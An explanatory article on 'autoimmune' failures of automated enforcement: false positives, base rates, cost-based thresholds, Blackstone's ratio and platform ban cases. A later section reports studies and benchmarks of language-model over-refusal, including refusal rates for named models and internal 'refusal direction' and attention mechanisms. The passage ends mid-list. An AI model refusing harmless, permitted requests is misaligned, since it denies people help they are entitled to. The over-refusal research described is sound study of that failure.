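# Autoimmune failures of automated safety enforcement

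## What an autoimmune failure is

Social media platforms, banks, AI companies and makers of security software run automated systems to stop harm. These systems remove posts, ban accounts, freeze payments, refuse questions and lock files away, often before anyone has looked at the case. An autoimmune failure occurs when such a system acts against the innocent people or sound computers it exists to protect. In the summer of 2026, for example, a user of the chat platform Discord reported being permanently suspended for allegedly posting child sexual abuse material. The picture was a screenshot from the video game Minecraft, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*.

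An *enforcement system* is software that detects suspected harm and acts on it by blocking, removing, freezing, banning or refusing. Many such systems score each case by how harmful it looks and act on every case that scores above a *threshold*, so a lower threshold is stricter. A harmless case that the system flags as harmful is a *false positive*, and a resulting penalty or block is a *wrongful action*. A harmful case that the system lets through is a *false negative*. For a given detector, a stricter threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives.

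Two measures of wrong flags can differ greatly. The *false positive rate* is the share of all harmless cases that the system flags, so it measures an ordinary user's risk of a wrong flag. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, so a reviewer needs it to judge how likely it is that the owner of a flagged account did anything wrong. Calculating one from the other requires the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful before any screening.

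### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All posts | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The detector's precision is 990 out of 10,980, or 9%, so about ten of every eleven flagged posts are harmless. Its owner could still truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, because it classifies 99% of all posts correctly.

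The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning a conditional probability around. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* (the share of harmful cases that the system catches) and false positive rate *f*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising the detection rate in the example from 99% to 100% therefore lifts the precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% lifts it to about 50%. Changing the population has an even larger effect. If one post in ten broke the rules, the original detector would have a precision of 92%, and on a test set in which half the posts were harmful, it would reach 99%. Precision measured in a laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to precision in real use. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*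 (2020) recommends precision for judging detectors of rare events, but warns that it misleads when the test data contain a higher proportion of the rare class than the real world does.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of the problem in computing. Intrusion detection is the automated search of computer records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, which might log a million records a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million were evidence of a real attempt. He then asked how low the false positive rate would have to be for alarms to be credible. If the detector caught every intrusion, a rate of one in 100,000 would still make only two-thirds of the alarms real. With a more realistic detection rate of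 70%, the figure fell to 58%. Even a false positive rate of one in 1,000 would mean that only about 2% of alarms were real.

These inputs were guesses, and Axelsson said that real figures for attempted intrusions were hard to get. The conclusion does not depend much on them, since it requires only that attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. He did not expect the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions were unlikely to grow at the same pace. Detectors still do not meet his requirement. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reviewed systems that search for unusual behaviour instead of known attack patterns, and found that most false positive rates were still around one in 100, with a rare exception at one in 1,000.

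Axelsson worried that too many false alarms would lead security officers to ignore the real ones. Research on plant operators suggested to him that people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. An enforcement system that acts by itself has no officer to ignore its false alarms, so each one becomes a wrongful action against somebody.

### Four families of failure

Autoimmune failures fall into four families, according to what the system does to the innocent party.

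People can lose their posts or accounts through wrongful takedowns and bans. On November 28, 2026, a software developer found his Google account disabled. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". A system that looks for signs of hijacking, meant to protect the account from thieves, had locked out its owner.

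The frozen money family covers bank accounts, payments and benefits. Ed Andersen, another developer in Sharma's report, wrote that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income, which got his YouTube channel removed from the programme that pays its creators. A single flag can cause failures in more than one family when one company holds both a person's money and their accounts.

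*Over-refusal* is an AI model's refusal of a harmless, permitted request. The model itself may decline, or a *safety classifier*, a separate model that screens requests or answers for dangerous content, may stop the exchange. Developers have serious reasons to block some requests. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to learn how to make the nerve gas sarin. But a paramedic who asks how sarin poisoning develops will use some of the same words, and a crude filter could block both requests.

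The last family consists of defences that damage their host. Security software may quarantine a file that the operating system needs, or cut off a server that is working normally. This harms the protected machine and everyone who depends on it. The more important the host, the greater the potential damage. Nouri wants defensive AI inside power grids and in the laboratories that assemble DNA to order, where it would halt production on detecting a toxin gene. A false positive in either place would stop legitimate work that the defence was meant to protect.

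### Three causes that look the same from outside

A user who loses an account sees the ban but not its cause. The cause may be a threshold that someone deliberately tuned to be strict, a detector that cannot distinguish two kinds of case, or a software bug.

We can picture harmless and harmful cases as two humps along a line, with the suspicion score rising from left to right. Biologists use this picture for the immune system. In *Protective microbiomes can limit the evolution of host pathogen defense*, the harmless hump stands for helpful microbes and the harmful hump for pathogens, and microbes to the right of a dividing line trigger an immune reaction. Because the humps overlap, no dividing line separates them cleanly. Moving the line far to the left is a strategy of "total vigilance", in which every microbe triggers a reaction.

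An operator who deliberately moves the line left accepts more false positives to get fewer false negatives. The band of probably harmless cases that the system then blocks is its *safety margin*. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) defends this choice for a detector of malicious computer commands. The detector produced far more false positives than expected because malicious commands were so rare. The paper still advises against adjusting it to lower its false positive rate further, arguing that extra alarms are better than missed attacks. That argument relies on human analysts who sift the alarms before anything happens, and it is much weaker when the software bans or blocks at once. How strict a threshold should be depends on the relative harm of the two errors.

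A detector that cannot tell two cases apart is a different problem. Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* quotes a statement in which the company conceded that this kind of matching can produce false positives. Users reported being banned over pictures of chessboards and other grids. If a chessboard scores as high as a real match, any threshold that spares the chessboard will also let the real match through. Fixing this requires better evidence, such as a different kind of comparison or a person who looks at the picture.

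According to Discord, its system should have paused the user's uploads while staff reviewed the flag. Instead, a bug issued bans and kept them from lifting automatically, affecting around 8,400 accounts between May and early July 2026. The incident therefore had two causes, a weak detector and a bug that no change to the detection threshold would have fixed. Without the bug, a wrong match would have only briefly paused a user's uploads. This all rests on Discord's own explanation, and Windows Central reported that a reader-written note attached to Discord's post disputed the claim that everyone had their account back.

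For someone with access to the system, the score of the wrongly flagged case is a good clue to the cause. A score just above the line suggests that the threshold is the cause, since a slightly looser setting would have spared the case while missing little additional harm. A score as high as those of the worst real cases suggests a problem with the detector. If the score was unremarkable, or the rules did not prescribe the penalty, the likely cause is a bug in the code. Outsiders rarely get to see scores. Google said only that its protections produce false positives in rare cases, which is compatible with both a deliberately strict threshold and a detector that confuses owners with thieves. The cause matters for responsibility as well as repair. If the threshold was deliberately strict, somebody accepted a number of wrongful actions in order to catch more harm, and one can ask whether they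 accepted too many. Nobody chooses to have a bug, although a company does choose how carefully to test for one.

### The immune comparison and where it fails

White blood cells called lymphocytes have receptors that recognise foreign molecules by their shape. The body generates these receptors largely at random, so some can fit its own tissue. If the lymphocytes carrying them attacked that tissue, the result would be an autoimmune disease. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) applies this idea to computer security. It proposes detector programs that watch the other programs on a machine and slow, suspend or kill those that behave abnormally, and it equates autoimmune responses with false alarms. Its remedy is modelled on the thymus, the organ where lymphocytes mature and where the body eliminates most of those that bind to its own proteins. A computer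 could likewise discard any detector that reacts to normal behaviour before deploying it.

The comparison fits in several ways. Many microbes have developed similarities to human cells as camouflage, as Karolinska Institutet's *The 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2025) explains, much as a fraudster imitates an ordinary customer. Speed also matters in both settings. Frank and Schmid-Hempel (2019), in *Evolution of negative immune regulators*, argue that a body must respond quickly to an invasion, which requires a low threshold that causes occasional false alarms. The body therefore needs strong regulators to shut down unnecessary responses. The 2025 Nobel Prize in medicine went to Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi for work on one such regulator, the regulatory T cells, which keep other immune cells from attacking the body. Mutations in the gene that governs these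 cells cause a severe autoimmune disease called IPEX. The nearest counterparts in an enforcement system are human review and appeals, which should have ended Discord's mistaken response but were disabled by its bug.

Even in a healthy immune system, most responses kill some of the body's own cells, which Somayaji (2007) calls "friendly fire" in *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis*. Some of this damage is unavoidable, and some comes from classification errors, which attackers can make worse. In extreme cases the response does more damage than the infection. Somayaji also notes that a body can replace its cells, whereas the parts of a computer system are much less disposable. This difference matters a great deal when the targets are people, whose livelihoods and family photographs are even less disposable.

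The comparison fails most seriously over who is harmed by mistakes. A body suffers from both the infections it misses and the tissue it destroys, so natural selection acts on the two losses together. *Immune Evasion, Immunopathology and the Regulation of the Immune System* states as a central principle of its field that the strongest possible defence need not be the best one, because defence takes resources from growth, reproduction and the body's upkeep. *Schedule and magnitude of reproductive investment under immune trade-offs explains sex differences* models the trade-off mathematically, combining the risks of death from infection and from the immune response to find the sensitivity that maximises survival. An enforcer and the people it flags usually don't share losses in this way. A platform that misses abuse may face regulators and bad press, but when it bans an innocent user, it loses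 one customer among millions and the user bears nearly all of the damage. The platform therefore has no incentive to set its threshold at the level that would be best for both together.

The separation is not always complete. A company whose security software disables its own servers is harmed directly, so the comparison fits best for defences that damage their host. Customers can also make an enforcer share the harm by leaving. After the Google ban, several developers said they would keep the company's AI products away from their main accounts, but they had heard about the ban only because the banned developer's post had reached millions of people.

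## Where a threshold should be set, in theory

The relative harm of the two errors determines the best threshold for an enforcer and its users together. Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, given all the information the system has about it. Let $C_{FP}$ be the harm done by a wrongful action and $C_{FN}$ the harm done by a miss (a false negative), each measured relative to the right decision in the same case.

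If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. The system should therefore act when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives $C_{FP} < p\,(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, and dividing gives the rule:

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful action. If the two are equally bad, the system should act when harm is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it should act when the probability of harm reaches 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Among cases right at that threshold, it will block 99 harmless ones for each harmful one. The proportion of harmless cases among all those blocked will be lower, because cases further above the threshold are more often harmful.

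The right threshold can vary widely from one case to the next. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that screens card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while approving it earns 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, while approving it loses the whole amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but it should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 3.8%, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is very probably legitimate.

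The rule also shows when a detector is worth using at all. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 990 of the 1,000 harmful posts in a million, along with 9,990 harmless ones. The table gives the total loss for that example under three policies, counting one wrongful action as one unit.

| How bad a miss is | Block nothing | Block flagged posts | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as a wrongful action | 1,000 | 10,000 | 999,000 |
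| 99 times as bad | 99,000 | 10,980 | 999,000 |
| A million times as bad | 1,000,000,000 | 10,009,990 | 999,000 |

In the top row, the platform would do best to switch the detector off. In the middle row, it should block every flagged post, although most of them are harmless. In the bottom row, it should block every post, because the threshold is about one in a million and even a post that the detector has passed has a one in 99,000 chance of breaking the rules.

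### Moving along the curve and improving the detector

The *receiver operating characteristic curve*, or ROC curve, plots a detector's detection rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold, which shows all the available tradeoffs between the two errors. A system that blocks nothing sits at the bottom left, with both rates at zero, and one that blocks everything sits at the top right, with both at 100%. Random guessing produces the straight diagonal between these two points, and a better detector's curve bends further towards the top left.

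The curve describes the detector alone. As *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* explains, it separates a detector's performance from the base rate and the costs, which then determine the best point on it. With base rate *b*, the operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as the curve is steeper than

$$\frac{(1-b)\,C_{FP}}{b\,C_{FN}}$$

If one post in a thousand breaks the rules and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, each extra percentage point of false positives must add at least about ten points of detection. If a miss is a million times as bad, a thousandth of a point is enough, which pushes the operator to flag nearly every post.

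Improving the detector moves the whole curve, so the operator can reduce both errors at once. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, treat accuracy and the choice of threshold as two separate ways to improve decisions. A company that announces it has halved its wrongful bans may have built a better detector, or it may have raised the threshold and let more abuse through. Outsiders need both error rates to tell which it did. If two detectors' curves cross, neither detector is better for every purpose.

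Some operators cannot or will not quantify the harm of both kinds of error. The Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, limits one error rate and then minimizes the other. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) traces it to their 1928 and 1933 papers on hypothesis testing, where the customary limit is 5%. A platform might decide to flag at most 0.1% of harmless posts and catch as much abuse as it can within that limit. It could instead fix the share of abuse it misses, which would leave innocent users with whatever false positive rate resulted.

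A detector tuned to stay just within such a limit on sample data is still likely to exceed it by a wide margin on new cases, according to *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). Limiting one error rate may also leave the other intolerably high. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) tested the approach on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. With one error rate limited to 25%, the other was well above that. They then allowed the system to leave uncertain cases undecided, and both rates were typically below 25% among the cases it did decide. Somebody still has to assess the undecided cases, and the guarantee does not cover that person's mistakes.

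### The case for deliberate over-reaction

A smoke detector that never went off by mistake would probably miss some fires. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses the same reasoning to explain why panic, pain, vomiting and fever so often occur without a real threat. Nesse imagines an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equal to 10,000, so the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. This matches the cost rule. Fleeing uses 100 calories even when the lion is real, so staying put is then 9,900 calories worse than fleeing, or 99 times the loss from a false alarm. Nesse adds that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but this holds only for noises right at the threshold, and the overall share is lower because the animal also flees from unmistakable roars.

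The argument has several premises, and an enforcement system may satisfy only some of them. The first is that the response does little harm to an innocent user. A short pause on uploads meets this condition, but a permanent ban does not. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm, pausing an innocent user's uploads does 10, and banning an innocent user does 1,000. The platform should then pause uploads at a suspicion of 1% and ban only above 50%, so no single threshold is right for both responses.

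Missing a real danger must also cause great harm. That is plausible for child sexual abuse material or instructions for making nerve gas, but much less so for spam. An AI company such as Anthropic relies mainly on this premise when it builds a safety margin around the most dangerous topics.

A further premise is that there is no time to find out more. *The “Clinician's illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* retells Nesse's argument with an impala that hears a sound too loud to be a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. The impala could investigate, but the delay might kill it, so a fast, all-or-nothing reaction is valuable. Some cyberattacks leave as little time. But a bank that has held a suspicious payment can often ring the customer before doing anything more drastic.

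Nesse's formula also assumes that the response prevents the whole loss, as fleeing does for the animal. Closing a fraudster's bank account may not, because the fraudster may open another. If fleeing prevented only a tenth of the loss, it would save 1,000 calories instead of 10,000, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%.

Finally, the simple model treats every alarm as a separate event with a fixed cost. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, which models animals that respond to other species' warnings, relaxes this assumption by including the energy reserves that animals use up when they flee repeatedly. False alarms can drain people's reserves too. A shopkeeper may cope with one frozen payment but go out of business after five, so the average cost of a false alarm can rise with the number of false alarms.

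### Blackstone's ratio

Criminal law has traditionally favored the opposite error. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the cost rule gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. Pi, Parisi and Luppi propose in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* that courts calculate such percentages from judges' stated ratios and give them to juries.

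Writers have never agreed on the number. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997) collected versions ranging from one guilty person to 5,000, with Benjamin Franklin at 100 and the medieval philosopher Maimonides at 1,000. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck reportedly preferred the reverse, that ten innocent people suffer rather than one guilty person escape, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. In the earlier example, a post flagged by a detector with 99% accuracy has only a 9.0% chance of breaking the rules, just below even Bismarck's threshold.

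The threshold is 91% for a jury and 1% for a frightened animal because the stakes differ. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) points out that Blackstone's principle gained prominence when death was the only penalty for many crimes. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Volokh quotes, objected that "everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing". Both observations fit the cost rule. Losing an account is far less serious than being hanged but may be far more serious than a wasted sprint, so neither example determines where a platform should set its threshold.

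A cost ratio is also easy to confuse with a ratio of errors. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that a jury that requires a 91% probability of guilt will not necessarily acquit ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts. Suppose that, on the evidence, 800 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and another 200 are each 5% likely. A jury that applies the threshold perfectly will convict the 800, of whom 40 are innocent, and acquit the 200, of whom 10 are guilty. That is four wrongful convictions for every wrongful acquittal. The ratio depends on how well the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty, so nobody can infer an enforcer's values from its error counts alone.

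Some lawyers reject the arithmetic altogether. Quantitative Jurisprudence's *Blackstone's Ratio in contemporary jurisprudence* quotes Keith Findley, who argues that in a free society it is far worse for a government to deliberately take away a citizen's liberty than for a private criminal to escape punishment. On this view the two harms differ in kind, so no ratio can weigh one against the other. The argument applies most directly to public agencies that freeze benefits. It is weaker against a private forum that people can leave, though people can't easily leave an account that holds their income and family photographs.

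*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* criticizes the principle for comparing the two errors within a single case and overlooking their effects on the whole system. It argues that the principle may protect innocent defendants less than people assume, or even leave them worse off, but concedes that the size of these effects is uncertain.

### Choosing errors at scale

*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) also starts from the system as a whole. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on over 105 million pieces of content, or about 1.1 million a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. If only 1% of those decisions had been wrong, the company would have made 11,000 mistakes a day. Douek concludes that error is unavoidable at this scale and that platforms must decide which errors to prefer. Under American free speech law, by contrast, courts consider one speaker at a time and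 would rather protect some harmful speech than silence a lawful speaker.

Douek's main example is Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical masks. The automated system blocked volunteers sewing masks for hospitals, while some scammers' advertisements kept running. Newspapers reported both as failures. Douek argues that some errors of both kinds were inevitable, and that the useful question is how many volunteers it was acceptable to block in order to stop a given number of scams.

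This argument does not automatically favour strict enforcement. The internet company Cloudflare offers a tool that compares images with known child sexual abuse material. Douek recounts that when Cloudflare was deciding how close a match should count, it worried that too many false positives would waste limited resources and overwhelm the people who handle reports. It let each customer choose a threshold, because websites differ in how exposed they are to the material and how many matches they can review. If looser matching is not always better even for this material, it is unlikely to always be better for milder offences.

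The claim that errors are inevitable could become an excuse. Douek cites a militia's event page that Facebook left up before violence in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in 2020. Mark Zuckerberg called this an operational mistake, but it later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, and that these reports made up 66% of all event reports that day. A miss on that scale is poor evidence that Facebook chose its threshold carefully. Douek therefore makes the argument conditional on disclosure, so that a platform asking the public to accept some error should publish how much there is.

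### Objections to the calculation

The most obvious objection is that the rule relies on guesses about how bad each kind of error is. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) gives the same rule and notes that it is sometimes "difficult or immoral" to assign these values. But every threshold implies a ratio between the two harms, whether or not anyone chose it. Banning people at a suspicion of 5% implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a wrongful ban. The guesses can also be rough. In the example of a million posts, blocking the flagged ones is the best of the three policies whenever a miss is between about 10 and 99,000 times as bad as a wrongful block.

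Feng and colleagues mention a workaround that sets the cost ratio by how rare each class is, which avoids judging how much worse one error is than the other. If one post in a thousand is harmful, a miss counts as 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold becomes 0.1%, which is the base rate. The system would then block every post with an above-average estimated chance of being harmful, only because harmful posts are rare.

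An error in the probability can be as damaging as an error in the costs. Developers often train detectors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Elkan gives a formula for converting the resulting scores to a different base rate. Without that conversion, a post with a 9% chance of breaking the rules can score 99%, high enough to meet even Blackstone's test.

Very large harms create a different difficulty, because they can swamp every other term. Volokh mentions a British writer who asked what use the ten-to-one ratio was if the freed men went on to plant a bomb. Once a miss might kill thousands, almost any suspicion seems to justify a block. Three replies reduce the force of this reasoning without removing it:

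- The relevant cost is the harm that a block would prevent, which is smaller than the whole catastrophe if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.
- A wrongful block may also have a large cost, for example when it stops someone who is working on a vaccine or repairing a security hole.
- A threshold of one in a million is meaningless if nobody can estimate probabilities that finely.

If the harm is still overwhelming after these corrections, adjusting the detector will not solve the problem, and the choice becomes whether to offer the service at all (the last column of the table). Douek raises this possibility for live video, where broadcasting violence may do so much harm, and moderation may be so difficult, that the technology should not be widely available.

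Even a detector with a low miss rate is likely to let something harmful through if people can try many times. If it misses 1% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but for a given detector that means more false positives. By the same calculation, a person who publishes 100 harmless posts has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if the false positive rate is 1%.

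A system that keeps track of earlier flags can do much better. Suppose it blocks each flagged post and closes an account after three flags in a row. An attacker would get something through only 3% of the time, while an innocent person with 100 posts would have about a one in 10,000 chance of losing the account. These figures assume that errors are independent, which they often are not. Someone who posts pictures of chessboards will quickly collect three flags if the detector flags chessboards as abuse. Likewise, an attacker who finds a gap in the detector can use it repeatedly.

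The last objection is that too many false positives reduce safety. Suppose staff must confirm each flag before it is acted on, and can review 5,000 a day. If the detector in the example sends them 10,980, they will review fewer than half and find about 450 of the 990 real violations. Now suppose a higher threshold lowers the detection rate to 80% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. The detector misses more violations, but it sends the staff only 1,799 flags, so they can review all of them and find 800 violations.

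Losing honest users has a similar effect. When they leave a service that keeps blocking them, the service loses the reports they would have made about real abuse, and harmful accounts make up a larger share of those that remain. Other honest users stay but avoid anything that might look suspicious. The cost rule still holds, since an operator can count these losses as part of the cost of a wrongful action. But even someone who cares only about preventing harm has a reason to limit false positives.

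### Why an enforcer may calculate correctly and still be too strict

The cost rule can show how far the threshold drifts when an enforcer leaves out harm that falls on its users. Suppose the enforcer bears the full cost of each miss but only a fraction *s* of the cost of each wrongful action. The threshold that minimises its own losses is

$$\frac{s\,C_{FP}}{s\,C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a missed violation and a wrongful action do equal harm, the right threshold is 50%. An enforcer that bears all the harm from misses but only 1% of the harm from wrongful actions will choose a threshold of about 1%. It will act as though a miss were 100 times as bad as a wrongful action, even if it calculates correctly and has no ill will towards its users.

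Elkan's bank shows how easily this happens. The $20 for refusing a legitimate payment is the bank's own loss from annoying a customer. If the refusal also cost the customer $200, perhaps because a hotel gave the room to somebody else, counting that loss would raise the bank's threshold for a $1,000 payment from 3.8% to 19%. A bank that ignored the loss would refuse payments with a probability of fraud between those two figures, protecting itself at its customers' expense.

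Blame works the same way as money. Douek observes that lawmakers have begun to set short deadlines for removing illegal posts, which platforms can meet only with automated tools. Such laws push platforms into removing too much, though their supporters seldom describe them as a choice between errors. Volokh records that during a poisoning case in Hong Kong in 1857, the attorney general said in open court that it was better to hang the wrong men than to admit that the British had failed to find the real criminals. An unsolved crime would have embarrassed the government, whereas a wrongful hanging would have harmed somebody else.

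A platform can also have a reason to set the threshold too high if it profits from what its system misses. While Facebook's system was blocking volunteer mask makers, BuzzFeed News reported that the company was still earning money from scammers' mask advertisements that the system had missed. Making such a platform pay for wrongful enforcement actions would make the problem worse unless it also had to pay for the harm it let through.

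## Controlled tests of over-refusal in language models

A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program written in the language Python. An over-cautious language model may refuse to answer because the word "kill" and the phrase "how to kill a python" also appear in requests to harm a person or an animal. Researchers test for this by giving many models the same harmless prompts and counting the refusals. Most tests also include some harmful prompts, to catch a model that passes by answering everything. The share of harmless prompts refused is the model's false positive rate, and the share of harmful prompts refused is its detection rate. Together, the two rates place the model at one point on the ROC plot.

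### How a model learns to refuse harmless requests

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary questions and answers. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a standard version of this method to three small open models, using 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but rejection rates for harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones rose above 20%.

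Training on one prompt affects others because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. When a model trains on refusing a harmful prompt *x*, its probability of refusing another prompt *x′* changes roughly in proportion to how similar the two are:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here *K* compares the gradients of the two prompts, meaning the parameter changes that would most alter the model's output for each. If the same changes would alter both outputs, *K* is large. Lu and colleagues sampled 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. They found that *K* between the harmful prompts and the look-alikes stayed high throughout safety training. Each training step that teaches the model to refuse to help kill a person therefore makes it slightly more likely to refuse the Python question. Partway through training, the smallest model had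 about a 10% probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

Researchers can also study over-refusal by looking at the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. They compare the average state for prompts that the model refuses with the average for prompts that it answers. The difference is a *refusal direction*. Pushing the state along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing the direction makes it less likely to. Safety training makes harmful prompts push the state more strongly in this direction, and harmless prompts that resemble them come to push it the same way. Simply removing the direction can make the model's answers worse. When Lu and colleagues tested a method of this kind on one model, its answers won only 36% of comparisons with those of the unaltered model, where 50% would have meant equal quality.

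Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, looked for where the model goes wrong by studying attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word contributes to what the model produces next. In the Python question, the noun "process" makes the request harmless. Across most layers, the models gave such nouns less attention in look-alike prompts than in either ordinary or harmful prompts. Boosting attention to the nouns did not help much, but damping a small set of attention heads (the units that compute attention in parallel) that seemed to link harmless nouns to refusal did. That intervention is better evidence of a cause than the attention patterns, which could have been a side effect.

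As with Discord's chessboards, loosening the threshold would let harmful cases through along with harmless ones. Fixing over-refusal requires separating the model's internal states for the two kinds of prompt.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, was the first test dedicated to over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, and others aim a violent verb at a harmless target, as the Python question does. Another 200 prompts are unsafe and serve as contrasts. A contrast to the Python question would keep the verb and replace the process with a person.

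Writing prompts by hand limits the size of a test, so *OR-Bench* (2024) generated its prompts automatically. A language model rewrote harmful requests into harmless prompts that still sounded harmful, and other models filtered the results. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and the benchmark adds 600 harmful prompts for comparison. Across 32 models, those that rejected more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the rank correlation at 0.878. Such a strong correlation suggests that the models differed mainly in how strict they were, and much less in how well they could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

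In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on four tests, including XSTest and OR-Bench. The table gives five of their OR-Bench results.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
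| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two failures was close to zero (−0.03). Airavata did badly on both and Qwen did well on both, so some models distinguish harmful from harmless requests much better than others. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found no significant correlation among 72 models that received instructions for a care robot. On average, those models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

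Part of the disagreement with *OR-Bench* probably comes from a difference in measures. *OR-Bench* counted rejections of harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. A model can respond to a harmful prompt safely without rejecting it, for instance by explaining why a stereotype is false, so a model with few rejections can look lax in *OR-Bench* and safe in Al Hasan and Biswas's study.

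Both tests have become easy for some models. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44% of the XSTest prompts that Al Hasan and Biswas gave it, compared with 4.22% for Llama-3-8B. Most models in their audit date from 2025 or earlier, so its rates should not be applied to the strongest models of late 2026. Low refusal rates on public tests can also be misleading, because developers can train on the prompts. Lu and colleagues disclosed that they trained on XSTest's safe prompts, so OR-Bench is the fairer test of their method.

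Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the prompts and judges differ. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 of XSTest's safe prompts and a manually filtered set of 962 from OR-Bench. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used a small language model to classify responses. Anthropic's models often responded to harmful prompts by pointing the user to support services, and the judge classified this as engaging with the request, although the responses gave no harmful help. On XSTest, the same mistake would count an unhelpful deflection of a safe prompt as a pass.

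### RefusalBench and the trouble with counting refusals

XSTest compares prompts that differ in several ways at once. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled test for biology. (An unrelated benchmark of the same name tests question answering.) The researchers, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wanted to know which models scientists could rely on to run automated protein-design work.

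Their test has 141 prompts in 47 bundles of three. The prompts in a bundle ask for the same task and differ in the protein involved. In one bundle, the user wants a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target:

- The harmless version targets EGFR, a human protein.
- The borderline version targets a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium.
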